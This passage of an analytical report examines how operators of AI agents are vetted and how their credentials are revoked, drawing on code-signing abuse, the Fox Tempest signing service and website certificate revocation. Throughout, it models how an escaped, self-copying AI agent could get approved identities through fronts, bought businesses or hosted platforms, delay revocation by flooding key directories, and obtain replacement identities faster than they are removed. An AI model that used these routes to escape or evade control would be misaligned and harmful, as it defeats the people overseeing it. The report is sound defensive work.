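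Stricter vetting probably made false identities more expensive, but criminals could still buy them. Authorities also sell "extended validation" certificates, for which they investigate the applicant more thoroughly. The seller behind the shop charged $2,500 for one, five to seven times the price of a standard certificate. Some of the difference reflects the cost of posting a hardware key to the buyer and the certificates' greater value to criminals, since Windows trusted them immediately.

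A probation period had a similar effect. Windows warned users about programs from an unfamiliar publisher until enough people had installed that publisher's software without trouble. The shop estimated that this took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless programs. One seller charged $400 for a new certificate and $800 for one whose reputation it had already built up.

A higher application fee may do less. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, analysed 3.2 million malicious signed files and found no significant relationship between what the ten largest authorities charged and how many of their certificates criminals abused. With only ten authorities to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

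They also found weaknesses in the identity checks. Authorities look applicants up in government registers and company databases, which are more reliable in some countries than in others. Armenia ranked 85th among countries by number of honest certificate holders, but was in the top three for holders whose companies didn't appear in a worldwide company database. That group had few certificates, but the pattern suggests that applicants choose countries with weak records. A list of agent operators that accepts companies from everywhere would have the same problem.

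Criminals also returned after being caught. After the certificate authority Sectigo revoked two certificates belonging to one malware publisher, the publisher obtained 16 more from it under false identities. Others got new certificates by slightly changing a company's name, for example by replacing a capital I with a lowercase L or adding an invisible character. An operator removed from a list of agents could try the same trick, or apply from a new domain with no visible link to the old one.

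### Signing as a service

Kozák and colleagues expected to find criminals who would sign customers' malware without giving them the certificate, but found none. By May 2025 a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was offering this service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a website where customers uploaded malicious programs and got them back signed. Plans cost $5,000 to $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. One ransomware group used the service to sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams.

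The signatures came from Microsoft's signing service, which checks customers' identities. Fox Tempest obtained more than 1,000 certificates, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. Microsoft had previously seemed good at preventing such abuse. In Zhao and colleagues' data, which ends in 2024, criminals abused its certificates much less than its market share would suggest.

Each of Fox Tempest's certificates was valid for only 72 hours. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with one stolen credential, but it didn't stop a group that could keep getting new ones. Agent credentials that expire quickly would have the same weakness if a rogue agent controlled an approved account.

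Microsoft closed accounts and revoked certificates, then sued the group and seized its website in May 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group had made millions of dollars from hundreds of fraudulent accounts. As Microsoft tightened its defences, the group changed its setup and tried to move its customers to another company's signing service. A rogue operator removed from one list of agents could likewise apply to another.

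The same business would be easy to run for agents. An approved operator could accept requests from paying customers, sign them with its own key and send them to sites. The sites would see only the operator's name, and the customers would never hold the key. This would be a rented identity, meaning a verified identity used by someone other than the vetted party.

### How an escaped agent could get an approved name

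Suppose the hosting company accepts signed orders only from operators on a well-run list. The escaped agent could form a company and apply. It could fill in the forms, but a company needs a director, so the agent would have to use a stolen identity or hire someone. Some countries have made this harder. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity, which would have hindered anyone setting up the kind of companies Kozák and colleagues found.

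The agent could also pay a real person to apply as the operator. That person has genuine documents, can answer questions on a video call and may not know that the client is an AI. Identity checks work badly here because everything the applicant says about themselves is true. As with paying someone to rent a server, the agent's main risk is that the person cheats or reports it.

The agent could avoid applying by buying an approved developer's business. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator's identity is the web address where it publishes its keys, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its history. Meunier and Major designed it this way for honest operators, but a buyer who takes over the address can also install new keys and keep the seller's reputation. The list's keeper would notice only if it checked for changes of ownership. If Cloudflare relists dormant bots automatically, someone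 might be able to buy an abandoned bot's domain and regain its approval by sending traffic.

The easiest way around vetting is probably to become a customer of an approved platform, such as a hosted browser, because the platform has already passed. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* warns that a site may trust the platform without trusting every user behind it, and says the company is experimenting with passing on information about the user. Until sites can act on such information, even a strict list will let in anyone who can sign up with the least careful platform on it.

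### Whether models can pass identity checks

An agent that doesn't hire a person would have to pass these checks itself. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests models on 20 groups of tasks that an agent might need to do to copy itself and survive. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The models could rent cloud servers but struggled with the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

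AISI's December 2025 results were higher, but they combined identity checks with other kinds of task, so they don't show how often the models passed an identity check. Both sets of results are also out of date, because models have since improved a great deal.

The agent that created fake GitHub identities in AISI's July 2026 tests didn't need an identity document for them, so this case doesn't show that an agent could get an invented person through the identity checks at a bank or card network.

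An agent may not need to be good at passing the checks if it can apply many times. If each application under a new name has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. A reviewer who notices that the ten applications share a phone number or a writing style could reject them all.

### When a rented identity pays for itself

For a criminal or an escaped agent, a false identity is an investment that lasts until somebody removes it. If V is the cost of getting through vetting, r the daily rent paid to the person whose name is on the application, e the agent's daily earnings after its other costs, and d the number of days until removal, then:

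profit = d × (e − r) − V

The agent breaks even when e = r + V/d.

Code-signing certificates show how low this threshold can be. Zhao and colleagues give a price of $539 for a one-year certificate from DigiCert, a large certificate authority. Malware signed with certificates obtained under stolen or invented identities went undetected for an average of 25 to 39 days after signing. A criminal who used a certificate for only that long would need to earn $14 to $21 a day to recover its price, not counting the cost of the false identity. The real threshold would often be lower, because authorities revoked fewer than a fifth of the certificates used to sign malware.

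Suppose, for illustration, that the escaped agent pays $2,000 for a company, its paperwork and an application, and $50 a day to the person who fronts for it. The agent earns $150 a day and loses its approval after 30 days.

| What the defender changes | Daily earnings needed to break even | Profit at $150 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $117 | $1,000 |
| Vetting costs $4,000 | $183 | −$1,000 |
| Rent rises to $100 a day | $167 | −$500 |
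| Removal takes 15 days | $183 | −$500 |
| Removal takes 3 days | $717 | −$1,700 |
| Limits on new operators halve earnings to $75 a day | $117 | −$1,250 |

The time until removal is probably the factor the defender can change most. Cutting it from 30 days to three means the agent needs to earn about six times as much, and honest operators lose nothing unless they are removed by mistake. Faster removal depends on victims reporting bad agents and on the list's keeper acting quickly on the reports.

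Doubling the cost of vetting also makes this agent unprofitable, but every honest applicant pays the higher cost too. If a list had 1,000 honest applicants and 10 rogue ones, the honest ones would pay an extra $2 million in total, or $200,000 for each rogue applicant. A deposit would cost them less. If the list's keeper took a $10,000 deposit from each operator and kept the money only after removing the operator for abuse, the escaped agent would need to earn $450 a day to break even. An honest operator would lose only the use of the money, worth about $500 a year at 5% interest, though some small developers couldn't afford the deposit.

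Limits on new operators work like Windows' probation period. The hosting company might accept only one order a day from each new operator for the first few months. This would frustrate honest newcomers and make approved businesses with a long record more attractive to buy.

Rent is the hardest for a defender to control directly, because it depends on how many people are willing to lend their names and how likely they think they are to get caught.

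All of this assumes each approval requires a new identity. If the agent could get five approvals with the same $2,000 of paperwork and used them one after another for 30 days each, its profit would rise from $1,000 to $13,000. Whoever keeps the list therefore needs to recognise applicants who return under a new name or domain.

The platform route costs much less. If an account with a hosted browser costs $20 and the platform closes it after three days, the agent has to earn only about $7 a day to cover the cost. Making the list harder to join would not change that. The platforms would have to vet their customers more carefully, or sites would have to limit what those customers can do.

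An agent pursuing a goal other than profit may not need to break even. If it has stolen $5,000 and needs a server for one day to copy itself elsewhere, it can spend $2,000 on an identity it will use only once.

### What vetting is still good for

Even imperfect vetting prices out some rogue agents. Microsoft contrasts Fox Tempest's prices with those of RedVDS, a service that rented servers to criminals for as little as $24 a month. A criminal who could afford RedVDS might not have been able to pay Fox Tempest $5,000 for signatures, and neither might an escaped agent that has just begun to earn money.

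Vetting also leaves records. Fox Tempest used false names, but all its signing activity went through an email address linked to a very small number of internet addresses. Its cryptocurrency payments also connected it to several ransomware groups. Records like these can help investigators find related accounts even when the name on each one belongs to a victim of identity theft. If an escaped agent had only published its own key, investigators would have little more than a domain registration and records of what the agent did on the sites it visited.

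When a real person has fronted for the agent, the records lead to someone the police can question and a court can hold responsible. That person may know how the agent pays and where it runs. The risk of being caught should also make fronts more expensive to hire, provided the rules make the approved operator answerable for whatever is done in its name. Responsibility for agents' payments was still unsettled when Visa launched its protocol in October 2025. VentureBeat asked who would be responsible if an agent made a purchase its user hadn't authorised, and Visa didn't say how it would handle such disputes.

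## Revoking credentials across millions of agents and sites

Suppose the bookkeeping firm learns that an escaped agent has copied its signing key. The hosting company and every other site that trusts the firm will keep accepting the agent's requests until they find out. Revocation means making verifiers stop accepting a credential before it expires, and it takes four steps:

1. Someone notices the abuse.
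2. Someone decides which credential to withdraw.
3. Every site that accepts the credential finds out.
4. Someone stops the rogue agent from returning with a new credential.

### Deleting a key under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth has no procedure for the third step. The firm can delete the key from its key directory, but each site has stored a copy of the directory and accepts the key until it refreshes that copy. The firm can't get sites to refresh sooner, because the protocol gives operators no way to contact them. A copy of the sample directory in Meunier and Major's draft lasts 24 hours.

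If sites refresh their copies at times spread evenly over the day, the share of sites that still accept the key t hours after its deletion is 1 − t/24.

| Hours after deletion | Share of sites still accepting the key | Sites, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8% | 958,000 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 875,000 |
| 12 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 23 | 4.2% | 42,000 |
| 24 | 0% | 0 |

In the copying experiment by Air and colleagues, a small model spread across four machines in under three hours. At that point, seven in eight sites would still accept the stolen key.

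The firm could tell sites to keep copies for only an hour. Together, a million sites would then fetch the directory about 280 times a second instead of 12. The file is small, so a large provider could handle that easily, and a small firm could pay a content delivery company to serve the file.

An operator may be able to get sites to drop a stolen key sooner by switching to a new key when it deletes the old one. A site that receives a signature made with an unfamiliar key may fetch the directory again, and the fresh copy will lack the stolen key. If ChatGPT visited a site every minute, the site could drop OpenAI's old key about a minute after the switch. This works only if the site chooses to fetch again and its stored copy didn't already include the new key. Meunier and Major recommend publishing the new key in advance for routine changes, but that would remove the site's reason to fetch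 again.

### When the key directory is down

If a site can't reach the directory to refresh its copy, Meunier and Major require the site to keep the keys it already has. Otherwise, an outage at OpenAI's directory would revoke ChatGPT's keys at every site that tried to refresh, and an attacker could cut off honest agents by flooding the directory with traffic.

But this rule also gives an escaped agent with a stolen key a reason to flood the firm's directory with traffic. While the directory was offline, sites couldn't learn that the firm had deleted the key. The draft sets no limit on how long a site may rely on an old copy. The key in the sample directory expires after 30 days, so sites that check the expiry date would stop accepting such a key then.

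A site could use different limits for different pages. The hosting company might rely on an old copy of the revocation list for several days when agents only want to read its prices, but refuse orders once that copy was six hours out of date. It would then lose some honest orders during a long outage, but a thief would have at most six extra hours to place an order.

### Six ways to tell sites

Other systems handle the third step in six main ways. The comparison below assumes ten million agent credentials and a million sites.

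| Method | Delay | Load | Privacy cost | If the service is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of revoked credentials | Until the next download | Grows with the number revoked | Very low, because sites download the whole list | Sites use an old list |
| Online status check | None, unless sites store the answers | One query for each check | The issuer learns which site an agent is visiting | Sites must accept agents unchecked or refuse them |
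| Compressed status list | Until the next download | At most 1.25 megabytes per download | Very low | Sites use an old list |
| Pushed security event | Seconds, if every link works | A million messages per revocation | The sender knows which sites subscribe | Sites keep accepting the credential |
| Very short-lived credential | Until it expires | Ten million renewals per lifetime | The issuer learns that an agent is active, but not where | Honest agents lose access as their credentials expire |
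| Central cancellation of a payment token | Until the next payment | Almost none | None beyond what the card network already sees | Payments fail, or the network approves some on the bank's behalf |

A status list gives each credential a number and one bit, which is 0 if the credential is valid and 1 if it has been revoked. A list for ten million credentials takes up 1.25 megabytes. If 1% of them were revoked, compression could shrink the list to about 100 kilobytes because nearly all the bits would be 0. A plain list of the 100,000 revoked credentials, at 16 bytes each, would take up 1.6 megabytes.

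Online checks slow down every request that needs one. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), the delay grows when agents pass permissions to other agents, because the site may have to check each link in the chain. If each check took 50 milliseconds, a chain of four links would take 200. The delay is acceptable in most cases, according to the paper, because a self-contained token is very hard to revoke without an outside check.

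A site can also check a central service for new revocations every few seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested this with a program that approves agents' actions in cloud systems. The program checked every five seconds, and revocations took effect in 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. When it lost contact with the revocation service, it refused all requests once its stored information expired. This is practical inside one company, but a million sites checking every five seconds would send 200,000 requests a second.

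An issuer can revoke a short-lived credential by refusing to renew it. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, relies on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves a full revocation system to its next version. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes left to use it, but the method fails if the thief can also renew the token. An issuer serving ten million agents would have to renew about 2,800 one-hour tokens a second.

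Cancelling a payment token is easier, because card payments already go through a network or bank that can refuse them, so nobody has to tell the merchants. But cancelling the token doesn't cut off the agent's access to things it has already bought, such as a month of server time.

### What happened with website certificates

Websites use certificates to prove to browsers that they control their addresses, and browser makers have tried several ways of handling revoked certificates. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of about five million website certificates. They then tested which of 30 combinations of browser and operating system detected revoked certificates.

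No mobile browser checked whether a website's certificate had been revoked. On desktop computers, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a certificate when it couldn't get the certificate's status. Browser makers chose this because users would otherwise blame the browser when a certificate authority's server failed. But an attacker on the same wireless network as the user could block the status check, and the browser would then accept a revoked certificate.

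Liu and colleagues describe how browsers rarely checked whether certificates had been revoked, so website owners saw little point in revoking them, which in turn gave browser makers little reason to start checking. Sites that accept agents have a stronger reason to check, since they may lose money to a rogue agent. But they also lose sales if they refuse honest agents when an outage prevents the check, so some will probably choose not to check, as the browser makers did.

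Published revocation lists could be far too large to download before opening a page. The median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes, but the largest was 76 megabytes. Google sent selected revocations to Chrome in advance, but these covered only 0.35% of all revoked certificates.

Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, turned off its online service for checking whether certificates had been revoked in August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each check revealed to Let's Encrypt which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. At its peak, the service received about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) argues that the service made nobody safer, because browsers either didn't check or did so in a way that gave no protection.

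Online checks on agents would leak different information. If the hosting company asked the issuer whether the firm's credential was still valid, the issuer would learn that the firm's agent was shopping for servers. The company behind a hosted browser already knows where its agents go, but an independent issuer would not otherwise know.

Browsers now rely more on information they download in advance. *How's Mozilla CRLite going now* (zhullyb, 2025) describes Let's Encrypt's decision as part of a gradual move away from online checks. Mozilla's CRLite packs revocations into a compact filter that Firefox stores on the user's computer, so nobody else sees which certificates it checks. Whoever builds the filter needs a complete list of certificates to avoid mistaking valid ones for revoked ones. Public logs provide that list for websites, but there is no equivalent for agents' signing keys.

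In January 2026, Let's Encrypt also made certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026) writes in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that revocation is unreliable and that many browsers and other programs stay vulnerable until a stolen certificate expires. If theft is equally likely at any time, a stolen six-day certificate would have about 80 hours left on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day certificate. Helme reports in *Blink and you'll miss them* that Google's certificate service also offers short lifetimes.

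Let's Encrypt keeps its six-day certificates optional because many website owners can't yet renew automatically. Its default certificate lifetime is dropping from 90 days to 45 over the next few years. Most agent operators are starting with new software, so they could build in automatic renewal.

### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had sometimes left out an underscore when checking that customers controlled their web addresses. DigiCert (2024) says the error affected about 0.4% of these checks and considers the chance of a mix-up practically negligible. Industry rules still required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

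DigiCert set out to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. It gave them a day to install replacements. Some who ran critical infrastructure said they couldn't do so in time without interrupting services. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* reports that Alegeus, a financial technology company in healthcare, went to court, and a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking.

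DigiCert then extended the deadline to five days. According to Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, it tried to limit the extension to customers with exceptional reasons, but so many applied that reviewing the requests overwhelmed its staff. It gave nearly everyone the extra time. The team that decides which authorities Chrome trusts told DigiCert that it had no power to grant exceptions.

Many customers didn't see the warning in the first 24 hours, and some thought the email was a phishing attempt. Most still replaced certificates by hand. One commenter on the incident report argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything at once and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but caused the outages that customers had warned about.

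DigiCert took five days to decide to revoke the certificates, then expected its revocation lists and status service to show the change within four hours. A company that signs credentials for thousands of agents would probably face the same pressure to wait, especially if hospitals or banks relied on some of those agents.

### Noticing the abuse

*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied code-signing certificates, which identify software publishers. It found that certificate authorities revoked compromised certificates an average of 171.4 days after malware signed with them first appeared. The rules gave an authority seven days after a report of abuse to revoke a certificate, unless its owner had good reason for a delay, so much of that time had probably passed before anyone reported a problem.

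Kim and colleagues also estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates. They used a method biologists use to count wild animals, which compares two separate samples. The fewer certificates the samples have in common, the more certificates probably remain undiscovered.

Owners often don't notice a theft either. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate programs after the theft. Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days.

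The attacker who stole METR's API key used it for about three weeks. Suppose an owner takes 21 days to notice a theft and another day to decide what to withdraw. If sites using Web Bot Auth keep each copy of the owner's key directory for 24 hours, they would take another 12 hours on average to learn of the withdrawal. Telling every site instantly would cut the total from 22.5 days to 22. If the owner noticed within an hour and decided immediately, instant notice would cut the total from 13 hours to one.

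Operators can notice a stolen credential sooner by comparing their own records with the signatures sites receive. If the hosting company sent the bookkeeping firm a daily summary of orders signed in the firm's name, the firm could spot one it hadn't placed. It could then discover a theft within a day, provided a person or program read the summary.

### A revocation that arrives but has no effect

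Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens after a revocation message arrives. Their experiments used gateways, programs that stand between an agent and its tools and decide which actions to allow. They divide revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system puts a message in a queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
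4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the credential and confirms that it has done so.
6. No forbidden action takes place during a set period.

They argue that only the last two stages justify calling a revocation complete. The records from the first four look the same whether every gateway has blocked the agent or one has missed the message.

To demonstrate this, the researchers set up eight gateways and two receiving systems, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but a firewall rule stopped one of them from passing it on to its gateways. Of the 225 actions tested, 112 went through, and each of those changed a file or a database. Once the researchers removed the rule and the revocation reached the gateways, the gateways blocked every action.

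The result was the same in all 60 repetitions, because the cut-off gateways handled exactly those 112 actions. Liu, Yu and Zhang stress that the figure isn't an estimate of how often this fault occurs in practice.

Another test used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In 20 runs where the revocation worked, the agent attempted 31 more actions and the gateway refused them all. In another 20 runs where the gateway missed the revocation message, the agent carried out 344 more actions and made 145 changes to files and databases.

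A second delivery route doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In one test, the issuer's system marked the message as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, so it was no longer available to collect. The issuer would have to keep the message available until every gateway had confirmed the block.

Proxies could have the same weakness. Cloudflare uses many servers to check signatures for many websites, and a confirmation from Cloudflare wouldn't prove that every server had stopped accepting a key. The bookkeeping firm could test this by signing harmless requests with the withdrawn key and seeing whether sites refused them.

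### Choosing what to withdraw

In the earlier hosted-browser example, withdrawing the shared key to stop one rogue session would also stop 999 honest ones. If each honest session is worth $2 to the hosting company, blocking the key for a day would cost it about $2,000, which would make sense only if the rogue session was likely to cost more.

The right response depends on how the rogue agent got its signatures. If a thief has copied the provider's key, the provider can replace the key, and its honest agents can continue with the new one. But if the rogue agent belongs to one of the provider's customers, replacing the key won't help, because the provider's software will sign that customer's requests with the new one too. The provider has to close the customer's account, unless customers have their own credentials that sites can block.

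An authority that revokes a certificate must also decide how far back the revocation applies. A signed program can remain valid after its certificate expires if it carries a trusted record of when the publisher signed it. The authority can therefore reject everything ever signed with the certificate, including legitimate programs, or only what the holder signed after a given date. If that date is too late, some of the malware stays valid. Kim and colleagues found 62 certificates with wrong revocation dates, which left 402 malicious programs valid. In newer data, Zhao and colleagues found wrong dates for 24% of the revoked certificates they checked.

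Agents' purchases raise the same question. Suppose a thief copied the firm's agent key on 10 June and the firm noticed on 20 June. The firm could dispute every order from those ten days, including its own, or only the ones it doesn't recognise. Either way, it has to cancel every open mandate that names the stolen key, because some may last up to 30 days.

An agent may also have permission from more than one source. Suppose a purchasing agent works for both a firm's manager and its accounts department. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link, so the manager could withdraw permission while the agent kept working for accounts. If both withdrew permission at once, the system would have to consider the two decisions together. If it considered them separately, each decision would leave the agent with one valid permission, and the agent would wrongly stay active.

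This precision is useful when a manager changes a plan. If someone has hijacked the agent, though, it is dangerous, and the firm should withdraw every permission the agent has, along with any it has passed to other agents.

### Who may order a revocation

Under Web Bot Auth, only the operator can delete a key from its directory. An escaped agent that publishes its own key has no reason to delete it, so each site has to block the agent's address separately. Sites also can't use the protocol to warn one another about an agent. They therefore depend on whoever keeps the list of approved operators, such as Cloudflare or Visa, to act for all of them.

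That gives the list's keeper a lot of power over honest businesses. Suppose a list has 990 honest operators and 10 rogue ones. In one month, the keeper receives mistaken or malicious complaints about 2% of the honest operators and genuine complaints about nine of the rogue ones. If the keeper removes every operator named in a complaint, about 20 of the 29 removed will be honest.

The keeper could start with a limited suspension that blocks new orders and payments immediately but lets the operator's agents keep reading public pages. A person could then review the evidence within a day. If the complaint was wrong, the operator would lose a day's orders. The suspension should stay in force during an appeal, because a rogue operator would otherwise appeal just to gain time.

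Courts can also delay a revocation, as happened in the Alegeus case. An escaped agent couldn't easily sue, but a person who had lent it an identity could. A contract that allows immediate suspension would strengthen the keeper's position, though DigiCert's contracts allowed revocation and a judge still temporarily blocked it.

The operator may have to pay for deals its agent makes before every site learns that the agent's authority has been revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, the principal, the person or company an agent acts for, can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know its authority has been withdrawn. Suppose a firm withdraws its agent's authority at 9 a.m. and the agent orders a $180 server at noon. If the hosting company hasn't heard about the withdrawal, the firm may owe it the $180. The paper proposes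 sending each revocation directly to a checkpoint at every business that deals with the agent.

### Whether an agent can come back faster than it is removed

Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of the 16 replacement certificates it had issued to one malware publisher. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of related certificates in which authorities had revoked some and left others active.

Some abused certificates may be impossible to revoke. Many Windows programs accept a revocation only if the authority signs it with the same certificate it used to issue the abused one. That issuing certificate may have expired, or the authority may have closed. Zhao and colleagues found this problem with 39% of the abused certificates that authorities hadn't revoked. Agents' keys could have a similar problem if an operator disappeared and its directory went offline, because sites might keep their last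 copy of the directory.

An escaped agent could try to get replacement identities before it loses its current one. Let b be the number of new approved identities it obtains per day using each active identity, and d the number of days until the list's keeper removes an identity. Each identity then produces b × d replacements on average. The number of active identities grows if b × d is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

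Suppose the agent starts with ten identities and uses each one to get another every ten days, so b is 0.1.

| Days until removal | Replacements per identity | Identities in the fifth generation of replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,430 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Fewer than 1 |

The keeper can also reject applicants it links to a removed identity. If removal takes 30 days, then to make the number shrink, the keeper has to catch more than two-thirds of the replacements when they apply. Making new identities harder or more expensive to get also helps, because it lowers b.

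Blocking can't keep a rogue agent out of a site that accepts any valid signature, because the agent can set up a new domain and key faster than the site can identify the old ones as rogue. Such a site has to limit what unfamiliar operators can do from their first visit.

If a hosting company cancels only an agent's credential, the agent can keep running on the server it has already rented and spend the rest of the month applying for another identity. The company also has to shut down the server, and any copies on other companies' servers will keep running until those companies do the same.
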